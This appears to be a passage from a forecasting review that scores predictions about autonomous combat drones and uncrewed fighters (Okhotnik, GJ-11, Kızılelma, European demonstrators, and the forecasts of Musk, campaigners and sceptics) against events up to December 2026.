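| August 2020 | Deliveries begin in 2024 |
| April 2021 | Deliveries begin in 2024 |
| 2023 | Trials end that year, so production can begin in early 2024 |
| January 2024 | Production begins in the second half of 2024 |
| August 2024 | The programme will finish on time (no date given) |

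Andrey Yelchaninov, a senior official of Russia's Military-Industrial Commission, made the April 2021 statement in TASS's *Russian troops to start receiving Okhotnik strike drone in 2024*. The single prototype was already dropping live weapons and three more aircraft were on the way, according to Shephard Media's *Russia looks ahead to 2024 for Okhotnik rollout*, so there was some basis for optimism.

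By January 2024 the schedule was slipping. Forecast International's *Russian Stealth Combat Drone Nearing Production* (2024) concluded that deliveries would probably not start before that December and might stretch into 2025, Borisov's original date. In August, Vladimir Artyakov of the state arms group Rostec acknowledged "shortcomings" but expected to finish "within the timeframe that we have set ourselves", according to Interfax's *S-70 Okhotnik heavy combat drone undergoes trials*.

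Two months later Russia lost one over Ukraine. Jennings reported in *Ukraine conflict* that footage posted on 5 October 2024 appeared to show a crewed Russian aircraft shooting the drone down. Unnamed Russian officials said it had malfunctioned during a test flight and that its escort had destroyed it for safety. But Ukrainian forces held the crash site, and photographs showed that the drone had been carrying munitions, including what looked like a glide bomb. This suggests a combat mission, or at least a trial in combat, which the Russian officials did not mention.

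Nobody outside Russia knows what went wrong with the Okhotnik. *Russia's $15 million stealth drone is back*, from the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, suggested that the drone malfunctioned or that Ukraine jammed its navigation or radio link. Either would be a poor sign for its autonomy. The Reaper and the X-47B had a fallback for such problems, but the Okhotnik kept flying towards enemy territory until the pilot of another aircraft stopped it.

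Work on Russia's Okhotnik continued in 2025, when analysts spotted one at a Russian test centre three times in satellite images. Estimates of how many Russia has built range from two to about four, and Euromaidan Press thought only one could still fly. By December 2026, Russia had not confirmed any deliveries to an operational unit.

Both official dates have therefore passed. The August 2020 forecast, which replaced the 2019 one when the Defence Ministry intervened, was wrong even with Fye's 30% margin, which ended in about April 2026. The 2019 forecast had a longer horizon, so its margin runs until late 2027 if it starts from the end of 2025, and Russia could still just about meet it.

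Justin Bronk identified some of the obstacles soon after the first flight, in *First Flight of Russia's S-70 Okhotnik-B UCAV*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI. He cited tight budgets, Russia's difficulty in replacing imported microelectronics because of sanctions, and an exposed engine that would show up on radar. Ukrainian investigators later found dozens of Western components in the wreck, along with round nozzles and visible rivets. Ukraine has an interest in belittling the drone, but the exposed engine is also visible in Russia's own footage from 2019.

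Russian delivery dates deserve very little weight. Officials repeated them without reporting test results, and moved them when a ministry wanted faster progress. Statements about events that outsiders can observe, such as the first flight, have held up better.

### China

China's government, by contrast, seldom says in advance when a stealth drone will enter service, so it has missed few announced dates. Most forecasts about its drones came from other countries.

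The Pentagon's 2015 annual report on the Chinese military repeated an estimate that China planned to produce more than 41,800 unmanned systems between 2014 and 2023. It also recorded that a stealthy flying wing called Lijian, or "Sharp Sword", had flown on 21 November 2013. The production estimate included machines of every size, so it can't be used to predict when a squadron would receive a stealth jet.

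In 2019 Bronk listed three known Chinese combat drone programmes in his article for RUSI: Sharp Sword, Dark Sword and the CH-7. He argued that China was not waiting for Western countries to overcome their doubts. This was right about Sharp Sword, which became the GJ-11. The other two show how unevenly such lists turn out:

- Dark Sword appeared as a concept model at a Chinese air show in 2006. Twenty years later there was still no confirmed flight.
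- The CH-7 appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2018, where its chief designer expected it to fly in 2019 and enter production in 2022. State media reported its first flight in December 2025.

Chinese developers rarely make forecasts that outsiders can check, but the CH-7's developer did, and the first flight was about six years late. The designer may have been trying mainly to attract buyers, which is the purpose of an air show. A model displayed there does not prove that the aircraft flies or that any air force has ordered it.

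The same caution applies to the FH-97 and FH-97A. Feihong, part of a state-owned aerospace group, showed the FH-97, a loyal wingman that looked much like the American Valkyrie, at Zhuhai in 2021. It showed a revised version, the FH-97A, in 2022. Publicity for the FH-97A described a drone that would scout ahead of a crewed fighter, carry extra missiles and absorb enemy fire. There is far less public evidence that a Chinese unit has one than there is for the GJ-11. In September 2025 China also paraded several new types of uncrewed jet through Beijing on trucks. This is better evidence than a model, but it doesn't show that the aircraft have flown.

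When a GJ-11 rode past on a truck in the October 2019 parade, outsiders could not tell whether it was a working aircraft. The evidence that it is one is now much stronger. *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV* (Satam, 2026) describes official footage showing more of the design, which China released on 9 November 2026, two days before the air force's anniversary. *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Beijing was also publicising the drone's first live-fire strike and its flights with crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters.

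Al-Monitor's *Turkey's unmanned Kizilelma fighter jet enters military service* (2026) dates the GJ-11's entry into service to 2025. Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026) is a little more guarded, citing a Chinese military expert who thought the model had "likely" achieved combat capability. That is a surprisingly modest claim for a state newspaper to print about an aircraft already in service. China may have given the GJ-11 to a unit before finishing its weapons trials, or it may have waited months to publicise the strike. The GJ-11 has probably been fielded.

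It is unclear how autonomous the GJ-11 is. Global Times credited the hit in the drone's first live-fire strike to two women from the air force's first group of female drone operators trained in-house. Operators could be supervising software that plans its own attack, or choosing the target and releasing the weapon much as a Reaper crew does. Flying beside a J-20 requires good automatic control, but humans could still be making the tactical decisions. A forecast that China would have a stealth drone in service by 2026 probably came true, but this footage is not enough to judge a forecast that a Chinese drone would fight with little human direction.

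Chinese official statements are hard to call unreliable in the way that Russian ones are, because they mostly describe successes after the event and give no details that can be checked. Their omissions matter more, because the public would probably not hear of it if the GJ-11 suffered years of delays or a crash. China's record may therefore look smoother than it was.

### Europe's demonstrators

Western Europe made strong early progress. The nEUROn, which France's Dassault built with partners from Italy, Sweden, Spain, Greece and Switzerland, first flew on 1 December 2012. When the partners signed the main contract in 2006, they had aimed for a first flight in 2011. The nEUROn dropped a bomb on a Swedish test range in September 2015. Britain's BAE Systems unveiled Taranis in July 2010 and expected to fly it the following year, but it first flew in August 2013.

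Delays of one or two years are normal for experimental aircraft. Both aircraft met their builders' goals, but like the X-47B, they were only demonstrators.

Britain and France began a feasibility study for a joint follow-on project in 2014. In March 2016 they announced a further phase, worth more than £1.5 billion, to produce full-size demonstrators by 2025 and form the basis of an operational aircraft after 2030. They never built the demonstrators, although the 2025 date had looked cautious because their companies had already flown two stealthy drones by the time of the announcement.

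In 2017 France agreed to develop a future fighter with Germany, and the next year Britain launched a rival project called Tempest. Bronk's article for RUSI blamed the decline of the joint British-French project on these competing fighters and the political disruption of Brexit, and did not cite engineering difficulties. The 2016 forecast depended on both governments wanting the same aircraft for nine years, but their agreement lasted only about two.

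Britain tried again with a smaller loyal wingman. In July 2019 its Ministry of Defence said a demonstrator could fly as early as 2022. The ministry cancelled the project, by then called Mosquito, in June 2022, before the demonstrator had flown.

Bronk also gave a broader reason for the lack of Western combat drones. He argued that a serious enemy would jam the data link, so a useful drone would have to find and attack targets without a person approving each shot. NATO governments did not want to face the ethical and legal questions this raised, at least in public. He considered the technology "already mature enough" but thought governments lacked the political will.

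Bronk was right about jamming, which remains an unsolved problem for American drone wingmen too. But the rest of his argument looks weaker in 2026. The United States and Australia avoided the ethical question by keeping a person in charge of firing, although this makes their aircraft depend on a communications link. The programmes Bronk listed ended for other reasons, such as the US Navy's change of requirements and the split between Britain and France. The technology also looks less mature than he suggested, since DARPA needed three more years after 2020 before it trusted software to dogfight a real aircraft.

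Airbus showed a full-size model of a stealthy drone called Wingman in Berlin in June 2024, intending it to accompany German fighters in the 2030s, but has since paused the project. In 2025 Airbus joined Kratos to offer Germany a version of the Valkyrie with Airbus software, aiming for 2029. This route is much quicker because the Valkyrie has been flying since 2019. France announced in October 2024 that it would use lessons from nEUROn to develop a combat drone that would fly with its Rafale fighters from 2033. If France keeps to that date, the drone will enter service about 21 years after nEUROn's first flight.

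British and French official statements are generally reliable about tests and spending, but their long-range dates are less useful because their accuracy depended on continued government funding.

### Turkey's head start

Turkey was in none of these groups. When Bronk wrote his article, the country had neither a stealthy demonstrator nor a jet-powered combat drone. Baykar was known for the Bayraktar TB2, a slow propeller-driven drone that a crew flies from the ground.

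Baykar published design images of the Kızılelma on 20 July 2021 and set a target of flying it in 2023. It flew on 14 December 2022, a little ahead of time. The state news agency gave a list of later milestones, based on a company statement, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Türkiye’nin ilk insansız savaş uçağı KIZILELMA envantere girdi*:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | First weapons tests, with two types of guided bomb |
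| November 2025 | Hits a jet-powered target with a long-range missile |
| December 2025 | Two Kızılelmas fly in close formation under their own software |
| May 2026 | Flies in formation with crewed M-346 jets |
| July 2026 | Hits a target with a supersonic missile; releases bombs from its internal bay |
| November 2026 | Baykar delivers the first three aircraft |

The missile test took place off Sinop, on the Black Sea coast, on 29 November 2025. The Kızılelma used its own radar to pick out the target and hit it with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile, which can strike from beyond visual range. Baykar says this was the first time an uncrewed combat aircraft had shot down a jet-powered target with such a missile. Australia's test came nine days later.

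The Turkish test was more demanding in one respect, because the radar was on the drone rather than on a nearby crewed fighter. But a target drone does not fight back, and Anadolu Ajansı did not report which decisions the software made and which were left to the operators. The Australian account is more useful here because it lists the commands.

Baykar also describes the delivery as a world first. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s Kızılelma unmanned fighter jet enters service* reports that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan confirmed the aircraft had joined the armed forces. If Al-Monitor is right that the GJ-11 entered service in 2025, China was first. Baykar's claim still holds for the English phrase "unmanned fighter jet", because the Kızılelma can shoot down other aircraft, while the GJ-11 is designed to attack targets on the ground. The claim is harder to defend with the Turkish phrase *savaş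 uçağı*, which means a combat aircraft of any kind.

The handover probably counts as fielding, because the aircraft had passed their acceptance tests and Baykar said they had begun active duty. Some doubt remains because Anadolu Ajansı did not name the receiving unit, three aircraft are too few for a squadron, and a handover is not the same as initial operational capability.

Most Turkish statements about the Kızılelma come from Baykar, the company that sells it. The dates of flights and deliveries are probably accurate, since Baykar flew the aircraft in front of crowds at an Istanbul festival in 2023 and the Turkish government has confirmed the handover. Claims that the aircraft was the first to do something, or about how autonomous it is, need more caution.

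### Who saw Turkey coming?

In his article for RUSI, Bronk set out to survey who was building combat drones, and he discussed the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia and China. He wrote that no NATO country had an openly acknowledged programme to develop or operate one. Turkey, a NATO member, had a programme within two years of the article and the aircraft seven years after it.

Bronk left out Turkey, but others may have predicted its unmanned combat aircraft. If Bayraktar's dream really is twenty years old, engineers at Baykar were thinking about such an aircraft in about 2006, and they may well have said so in Turkish. The American roadmaps don't show whether anyone predicted it, because they set out what the United States would buy. Still, Bronk's list was reasonable for 2019, and its omission needs explaining because Turkey would be among the first countries to build such an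 aircraft.

One forecaster looked at which countries had demonstrators, but this was a poor guide to which would put combat drones into service. The United States, Britain and France had all flown stealthy combat drones by the end of 2013, and as far as is publicly known, none had one in service in December 2026. China, the exception, took about twelve years to get from first flight to service, while Turkey took just under four.

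Part of the explanation is that Baykar, by its own account, paid for the Kızılelma's development itself. It could afford to, having exported $2.2 billion worth of drones in 2025 and earned around 90% of its recent revenue abroad. It therefore did not need a parliament to approve each stage or two governments to agree on what the drone was for, so disputes like those that ended UCLASS and the Anglo-French project could not stop the Kızılelma in the same way.

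Turkey also had a stronger reason to want the aircraft. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, after it bought Russian air defence missiles, and sanctioned its defence procurement agency in 2020. Al-Monitor linked the Kızılelma to Ankara's efforts to rely less on foreign suppliers. A country that can buy F-35s has less need to develop a combat drone quickly. O'Hanlon made a similar point about the wars after 2001.

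These explanations come easily in hindsight, and Turkey is only one case. Many companies with money and a patriotic purpose have failed to build a jet. Someone in 2019 who knew about Baykar's exports and the American sanctions could have raised their estimate of Turkey's chances, but probably not enough to call success likely.

The harder lesson is about what the forecast should cover. Suppose that in 2019 an analyst gave each of eight countries a 10% chance of fielding a jet-powered combat drone by the end of 2026. If the eight outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one country would succeed was

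1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

so the analyst should have expected somebody to do it, while doubting every single candidate. The real figure would differ, because the outcomes are not independent. Cheap computers and good sensors help everyone at once, and countries copy each other. But the general point holds. "The US Air Force will have autonomous fighters by 2026" and "some air force will have them" are very different forecasts, and people who wrote about "the future of air combat" in the 2010s often did not say which they meant.

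Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a system from any technologically developed country counts, so Turkey's delivery of the Kızılelma could turn some optimistic forecasts that failed for the United States into hits. That would be fair to a forecaster who predicted that the technology would arrive somewhere, provided that the Kızılelma's software makes enough decisions on its own to qualify as autonomous, but too generous to one who was writing about American squadrons and had never considered Turkey.

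## Predictions by researchers, campaigners, journalists and Elon Musk

Many of the decade's best-known predictions came from people who had no aircraft to sell or programme to defend, and so had less reason than a manufacturer or ministry to promise an early date. But they often gave no date, and many were vague about which kind of weapon they meant. "Killer robot" could mean a sentry gun, a small exploding drone or a stealth bomber.

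Optimistic and sceptical forecasts are hard to compare when they have no date. A forecast that uncrewed fighters will come can be confirmed but never refuted, because they could always arrive later. For the same reason, no one can confirm a forecast that they will never replace pilots, though events could refute it. To treat both sides alike, each forecast below has a resolution criterion and a verdict for December 2026. Forecasts with a date also get the 30% margin that Fye's team allowed.

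### Killer robots in 20 to 30 years

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons. Its best-known forecast is that such weapons could exist within 20 to 30 years, or between 2032 and 2042. Human Rights Watch attributed this estimate to "some military and robotics experts" and wrote only that the weapons "could be developed" in that time. The Express Tribune reported the period as 20 to 30 years or "even sooner", so almost no arrival date would count as too early.

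The implied event is fairly clear. Human Rights Watch defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, including weapons whose human supervisor has too little control to matter. A weapon counts as "developed" once it works, even if no army has bought it. With the 30% margin, the forecast period runs from November 2026 to November 2051, so it has only just begun.

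The forecast that fully autonomous weapons would be developed may already have come true when it was made. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The Harpy searches for enemy radar signals and attacks their source without a person choosing the particular radar. That seems to meet the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, but Human Rights Watch listed the Harpy as a precursor and wrote that none yet existed.

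The forecast can reasonably be defended because the campaigners were mainly worried about weapons that attack people, and a radar is much easier to recognise than a combatant. Their example was a soldier who has to tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy by understanding what the person intends. No armed force has publicly shown that a weapon can do this reliably. So the forecast either came true more than thirty years early or is still open, depending on how hard a decision the weapon must make to count.

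The campaigners also quoted two bolder estimates from Britain's Ministry of Defence, both made in 2011. The ministry thought that real artificial intelligence, as opposed to "complex and clever automated systems", was between 5 and 15 years away, and it gave 2025 as a possible date for swarms that needed no human control. Many experts at the time thought that weapons would never match human intelligence. The first estimate has held up well, since by 2026 AI could match or beat people at a wide range of intellectual work. The swarms are behind schedule, but the estimate will still fall within the 30% margin if they arrive by 2029.

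### "Feasible" or "deployed"

In July 2015, the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it by then, according to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). The letter, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), stated that deploying such weapons was "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades".

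The signatories gave the example of an armed quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that searches for and kills people who meet pre-defined criteria. They were not writing about fighters, and they excluded cruise missiles and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions.

"Feasible" is a much weaker word than "deployed". The Independent's *Stephen Hawking, Noam Chomsky and thousands of others sign open letter* told readers that autonomous killing machines "could become a reality" within years, which sounds more like a forecast that somebody would have them. If "years, not decades" means less than ten years, the deadline was July 2025, and the verdict depends on the verb:

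| Reading | What had to happen by July 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Engineers could build a small armed drone that finds and attacks people by itself | True |
| Used | An armed force used one in combat at least once | Possibly true, in Libya in 2020 |
| Deployed | Armed forces used them routinely | False |

If the same sentence is treated as a certain prediction, it gets a perfect Brier score of 0 in the top row and the worst possible score of 1 in the bottom row. The signatories used the word in the top row, so it is fair to judge their prediction correct. But it carried little risk, because small drones, cameras and software that could pick out a person in a picture were all available in 2015. A crude version of the weapon was arguably already feasible when they signed.

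In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel wrote that such weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen and attacked a person by itself, and the manufacturer has said that an operator must select the target. The report is good evidence that the technology was feasible, but weak evidence that anyone had used it as the signatories feared.

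A 2015 open letter from AI and robotics researchers predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It argued that the weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply once one major power pushed ahead. Small attack drones are now mass-produced cheaply, but drones that choose their own human targets are not yet.

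The Future of Life Institute still displays the letter and invites people to sign it, and more than 34,000 have done so. The words "within years, not decades" have not changed, so a new reader could easily count those years from today rather than from when the letter was published.

### The robotic age, with no date

Robert Work and Shawn Brimley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) expected uncrewed and autonomous systems to become central to warfare. In *20YY* (2014), they wrote that this was "no longer a matter of if, but only a matter of when". They called this future "20YY" to avoid arguing about the decade, so their forecast, taken literally, has a deadline of the end of 2099.

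That makes the main forecast nearly impossible to fail, but they also made more specific ones:

| What they expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commercial companies would drive the key technologies | Right for small drones, which use many commercial parts |
| Countries other than the United States could move first and surprise it | Right: Turkey fielded an uncrewed fighter first |
| Armed forces would use large numbers of cheap, expendable drones | Right in Ukraine; not yet true of American combat jets |
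| Swarms would find targets and people would authorise attacks on them | Right about who authorises attacks; swarms remain rare |
| Better communications would ease worries about losing contact with drones | Mostly wrong so far |

Work and Brimley based the last forecast on new satellites, laser links and radios that are hard to jam. Some of these arrived, but jamming has improved too, and drones in war still often lose contact with their operators. They did, however, expect autonomy to be useful where links were fragile.

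A few months later Work became deputy secretary of defence, so he could help bring about what he had forecast. CNAS later described *20YY* as the intellectual foundation of his "third offset strategy", an effort to keep the US military ahead through new technology. In 2016 Work was publicly backing the pairing of uncrewed jets with piloted fighters, according to Fortune (2016). The magazine pointed out that the Air Force already had retired F-16s that Boeing had turned into target drones. The uncrewed wingmen that the Air Force eventually ordered were new designs.

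Paul Scharre, who led the think tank's work on the subject, developed the idea of swarms in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), which argued that large groups of cooperating robots could bring greater numbers, coordination and speed to the battlefield. An article based on it, *'Swarms of Cooperative, Autonomous' Robots to Hit Battlefields* (Kredo, 2014), predicted that swarms would arrive "in the near future". In his Senate testimony, *Future of Warfare* (2015), Scharre expected the changes to take longer, unfolding over "the coming decades".

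In the same testimony, Scharre called machine intelligence "brittle", meaning that it could outperform people at narrow tasks but performed badly at unfamiliar ones. He expected combinations of people and machines to work best for the foreseeable future. This agrees with what DARPA found when it moved its dogfighting software out of the simulator. He also told the senators that defence spending is a prediction about which weapons will be useful. By that measure, the United States in 2015 was forecasting a mostly crewed air force, regardless of what its roadmaps suggested.

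In his October 2014 War on the Rocks article, *Do Drones Have a Future?*, he treated the Navy's UCLASS drone as a test of whether the Pentagon was serious about future threats or would give up combat drones "to preserve pilots' jobs". The Pentagon turned UCLASS into a tanker sixteen months later, so the Navy failed his test. But the Air Force later ordered armed wingmen, which suggests that one cancelled programme was a poor guide to the whole Pentagon. He also wrote that the Marines did not need a stealthy combat drone like the Navy's or the Air Force's, but they are now developing a wingman from the Valkyrie.

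Scharre still held his general view in 2018. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald had interviewed American ground troops, who preferred air support from crewed aircraft, and argued that better drones would not change this. Scharre replied in Foreign Affairs that troops would learn to trust drones (the exchange is excerpted in *Are Drones The Future Of War?*, 2018). The war in Ukraine supports him on drones in general, since soldiers there rely on them every day. It is weaker evidence about whether troops would trust a drone that chose its own targets near them.

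### Foreign Policy's unmanned wingman

Journalists usually made bolder forecasts about fighters than researchers did. In 2013, a few months after the X-47B landed on a carrier, Foreign Policy published an article on the unmanned wingman. *The unmanned wingman* (Payne, 2013), on the robotics website Robohub, quoted its central forecast that what had been science fiction was "only years away from reality". The Foreign Policy article also said that recent achievements "clearly" showed that uncrewed fighters would have a major role in air combat.

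"Only years away" could mean three years or thirty, but a reader in 2013 probably expected uncrewed fighters sooner than they arrived. Turkey received its first ones thirteen years later, and by then the US Air Force had ordered uncrewed wingmen but not fielded any. The forecast of a major role is still unresolved, because no uncrewed fighter is publicly known to have fought another aircraft in a war.

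The evidence was also weaker than "clearly" suggests. The X-47B had shown that software could land an aircraft on a ship, which has little to do with fighting other aircraft. Payne made a more modest prediction of his own, hoping that the military's discipline about acknowledging the limits of its systems would keep a person in the loop, even during air combat. The American and Australian wingmen do keep a person in the loop in 2026.

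### What Elon Musk said

On 28 February 2020, Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, told an Air Force Association conference in Florida that "the fighter jet era has passed". The audience included the Air Force's chief of staff, and the remark made headlines. The rest of his answer did not describe machines that would soon fight by themselves, although the quotation alone is easy to read that way.

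Musk expected "locally autonomous" drones, according to the transcript in The War Zone's *Elon Musk Says Era Of Fighter Jet Is Over*. A person would still have to authorize damaging or destroying anything other than an autonomous drone, which, taken literally, means that drones could shoot at each other without permission. He called the development dangerous and said he was describing what would happen, not what he wanted. His forecast is compatible with the 2015 letter he had signed, because the letter asked for a ban only on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

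Later that day Musk tweeted that the F-35 should have a competitor. He described a drone fighter "remote controlled by a human, but with its maneuvers augmented by autonomy", against which the F-35 "would have no chance". Military & Aerospace Electronics (2020) took this to mean that fighter jets were still relevant but onboard pilots were not.

The aircraft in the tweet would be less autonomous than the loyal wingmen the Air Force later ordered. A person on the ground would fly it, and software would help with the turns. With no pilot on board, it could make manoeuvres that a human body couldn't withstand, but remote control is difficult in a dogfight because the signal takes time to travel and the enemy will try to jam it. To keep fighting after losing its link, the aircraft would need the "local" autonomy that Musk had described on stage.

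His statements therefore need separate verdicts:

| Statement | Implied test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The fighter-jet era has passed | Air forces have stopped ordering crewed fighters | False in 2020 and in 2026 |
| Locally autonomous drones are the future of air warfare | They do most of the fighting in the air | No date; has not happened |
| The F-35 would have no chance against a drone fighter | A drone of this kind fights an F-35 | Nobody is known to have tried it |

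The first verdict is harsh if Musk meant only that crewed fighters were in decline. The War Zone agreed with that weaker claim, writing that the fighter era was "at the very least, in its twilight". But that phrase gives no date for the era's end, and the United States has since ordered the development of two new crewed fighters, the F-47 and the F/A-XX.

Musk later hardened his position. In November 2024 he wrote that crewed fighters "are obsolete in the age of drones" and that "idiots" were still building them, according to Air Force Times (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that he also attacked the F-35's design and played down the value of stealth. By then he was advising President-elect Donald Trump and had been chosen to look for cuts in government spending, so he might have been able to help make his forecast come true. Four months later, however, the Air Force ordered a new crewed fighter,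 the F-47.

Frank Kendall, who was still Air Force Secretary, replied that Musk was a good engineer but "not a warfighter". He thought something like Musk's vision was possible in "more like decades" than centuries. Kendall was not opposed to the technology, having ridden in the AI-flown X-62A seven months earlier. General David Allvin, the Air Force's chief of staff, expected the best results from teams of people and machines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Leaders See ‘Human-Machine Teams’—Not Robots—as Future of Airpower*. Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS raised a more practical objection. She said most of the drones the Pentagon was buying for sheer numbers were far less capable than crewed aircraft, as reported in *Elon Musk Says Human-Piloted Fighter Jets like the F-35 Are Obsolete* (Pickrell, Epstein and Jankowicz, 2024).

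### How officers and analysts replied in 2020

The first generals to reply to Musk reacted more mildly than the audience, which had gasped. General Mike Holmes, who led the command responsible for the Air Force's fighters, doubted that Musk wanted to "park them all today". He told a conference the following week that the Air Force would need crewed fighters and bombers "for a long time", Air Force Times (2020) reported. But he was willing to consider replacing some older F-16s with something closer to Musk's idea. Lieutenant General Eric Fick, who ran the F-35 programme, said the F-35 would also be around for a long time.

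Holmes gave a more useful reason than most. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘The Fighter Jet Era Has Passed’* (2020), he said the complicated games AI had learned to play were ones in which it knew "100 percent of the information". A pilot has to act without knowing everything. Heron's program had complete information when it won DARPA's simulated dogfights five months later. This was the main weakness of the result, and Holmes had anticipated it.

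He also offered a path to bringing autonomous aircraft into the fleet alongside crewed fighters in about 2025–27, according to a press report quoted in the forum thread *Live Long and Prosper*. The Air Force plans to have its first wingmen in service towards the end of the decade. The 30% margin, measured from the end of 2027, runs until about early 2030, so this forecast could still count as a hit. Few officials or outsiders gave a date for American wingmen that has held up as well.

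Arthur Holland Michel, who co-directed Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, thought autonomous resupply might be possible within five years but dogfighting would take much longer. Software dogfought a crewed F-16 in September 2023, three and a half years later. He was much too pessimistic if a test counts, but he has been right so far if the software has to be in an operational fighter. He described the likely result well, as a mixture of crewed aircraft and many uncrewed "wingmen" that would find targets and release weapons for them.

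In 2020, Doug Birkey of the Mitchell Institute, a think tank linked to the Air Force Association, warned against mistaking "the distant promise of autonomy" for an answer to current threats. But *Manned-Unmanned Aircraft Teaming* (Birkey, Deptula and Stutzriem, 2018) had proposed using affordable uncrewed aircraft to supplement a small fleet of expensive stealth fighters. The Air Force's current plan is similar, although an "affordable" aircraft now costs roughly $25 million.

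### The sceptics

Colonel Mike Pietrucha, a US Air Force officer, gave one of the decade's most accurate descriptions of a loyal wingman in *The Next Lightweight Fighter* (2013). He believed that engineers could not build a control system to match the senses and judgement of a trained crew, and concluded that uncrewed combat aircraft would not replace crewed fighters. But he thought they could still be useful as "literal wingmen of limited capabilities", which would fly themselves and carry out set routines while a human in a nearby aircraft did the thinking.

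Pietrucha's forecast of the relationship between pilot and wingman was roughly correct. His reason was weaker, because seven years later software beat trained pilots in simulated dogfights, although it had information that no real aircraft would have. He could still be right about what the Air Force would buy even if he misjudged what software could eventually do.

Pietrucha predicted that the next American fighter would have a pilot, disagreeing with Navy Secretary Ray Mabus. Scharre called Pietrucha's conclusions "deeply flawed" in his War on the Rocks reply, *Yes, Unmanned Combat Aircraft are the Future*. He thought Pietrucha was wrong to treat robots as if they were warfighters and to expect them to be "fully autonomous". Scharre argued that an uncrewed fighter would not need to match a pilot at everything if people kept making the important decisions.

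Later events give both of them some support. The Air Force's next big fighter, the F-47, has a pilot, as Pietrucha expected. But the Air Force also classes its new uncrewed wingmen as fighters, and they went into production before the F-47. Going by the official designation, the next American fighter could therefore be called uncrewed.

The opinion piece *The End Of History And The Last Manned Fighter?* (2015) made another sceptical argument, based on money. It argued that an air force can afford to lose a cheap drone when something goes wrong, but that an expensive aircraft should carry a pilot who might bring it home. Its example was an American RQ-170 spy drone that came down in Iran in 2011. It also argued that an uncrewed version of the Air Force's planned bomber would save very little, because the aircraft would cost about $600 million and needed a crew for nuclear missions anyway.

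Russia's loss of an Okhotnik over Ukraine in 2024 supports this argument, because a pilot aboard might have been able to turn back. The bomber, now called the B-21, made its first flight in 2023 with a crew. China's GJ-11 is a counterexample, because it is a large, stealthy, uncrewed aircraft that is probably in service. But the argument explains why cheap aircraft would be the first to fly without pilots, which many of the enthusiasts' arguments did not.

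A more general forecast came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2020. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warned that many of the military's autonomy projects would "never reach fruition" and that others would fail to scale up or see little use. The sceptics score as follows:

| Forecast | What would prove it wrong | December 2026 |
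|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft will not replace crewed fighters (2013) | An air force replaces its crewed fighters with them | Holds, but has no end date |
| The next American fighter will have a pilot (about 2015) | The next one ordered has no pilot | Right for the F-47; wrong if wingmen count as fighters |
| Costly combat aircraft will keep their pilots (2015) | An air force fields a costly uncrewed one | Holds for the United States; doubtful for China |
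| Autonomous dogfighting will come long after 2025 (2020) | Software dogfights by about 2025 | Wrong for tests; right so far for operational fighters |
| Many autonomy projects will fail (2020) | Nearly all of them succeed | Probably right, but "many" has no threshold |

The sceptics predicted what air forces would buy better than the enthusiasts did, partly because new aircraft programmes often run late or end early. "Not yet" is therefore usually a safe forecast, as O'Hanlon's review of his own forecasts also showed. The sceptics were less accurate about what software would be unable to do.

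### Small drones got there first

Forecasters were perhaps wrong to look for the first autonomous weapons among fighters. In Ukraine, small drones have changed the war, while the large combat jets in the roadmaps have played almost no part. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, estimated that drones carried out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities.

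These numbers measure how widely both armies use drones, not how autonomous the drones are. CSIS said the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems is a "tether", meaning that each one depends on a continuous link to a human operator. That is a little too sweeping, because a basic Shahed needs no operator in flight. It is automated rather than autonomous, however, since it flies to coordinates loaded before launch.

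Some small attack drones have autonomous terminal guidance. The operator flies the drone by video and marks a target on the screen. Software then tracks the target by comparing each new picture with the last, and steers the drone towards it. The software finishes the attack even if the operator loses contact, which often happens in the final seconds, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings or comes close to a jammer.

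Terminal guidance is a useful but narrow form of autonomy. The operator has already decided that the object is a tank and not a tractor, and the software only has to follow it. Heat-seeking missiles have followed a chosen target since the 1950s, and few people would call them autonomous combat aircraft. A loitering munition that searches for its own target, such as the Harpy, makes a more important decision, though it looks only for radars.

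So autonomy over the attack itself did reach combat first in small, cheap, disposable aircraft. Their task is easier than a fighter's, because most of their targets are on the ground and slow or stationary. Armies can also accept more mistakes from a drone that would destroy itself anyway, and can try new software without risking an expensive aircraft. More complex autonomous flying has advanced further in large jets such as the X-62A, where software has to respond to an opponent's manoeuvres.

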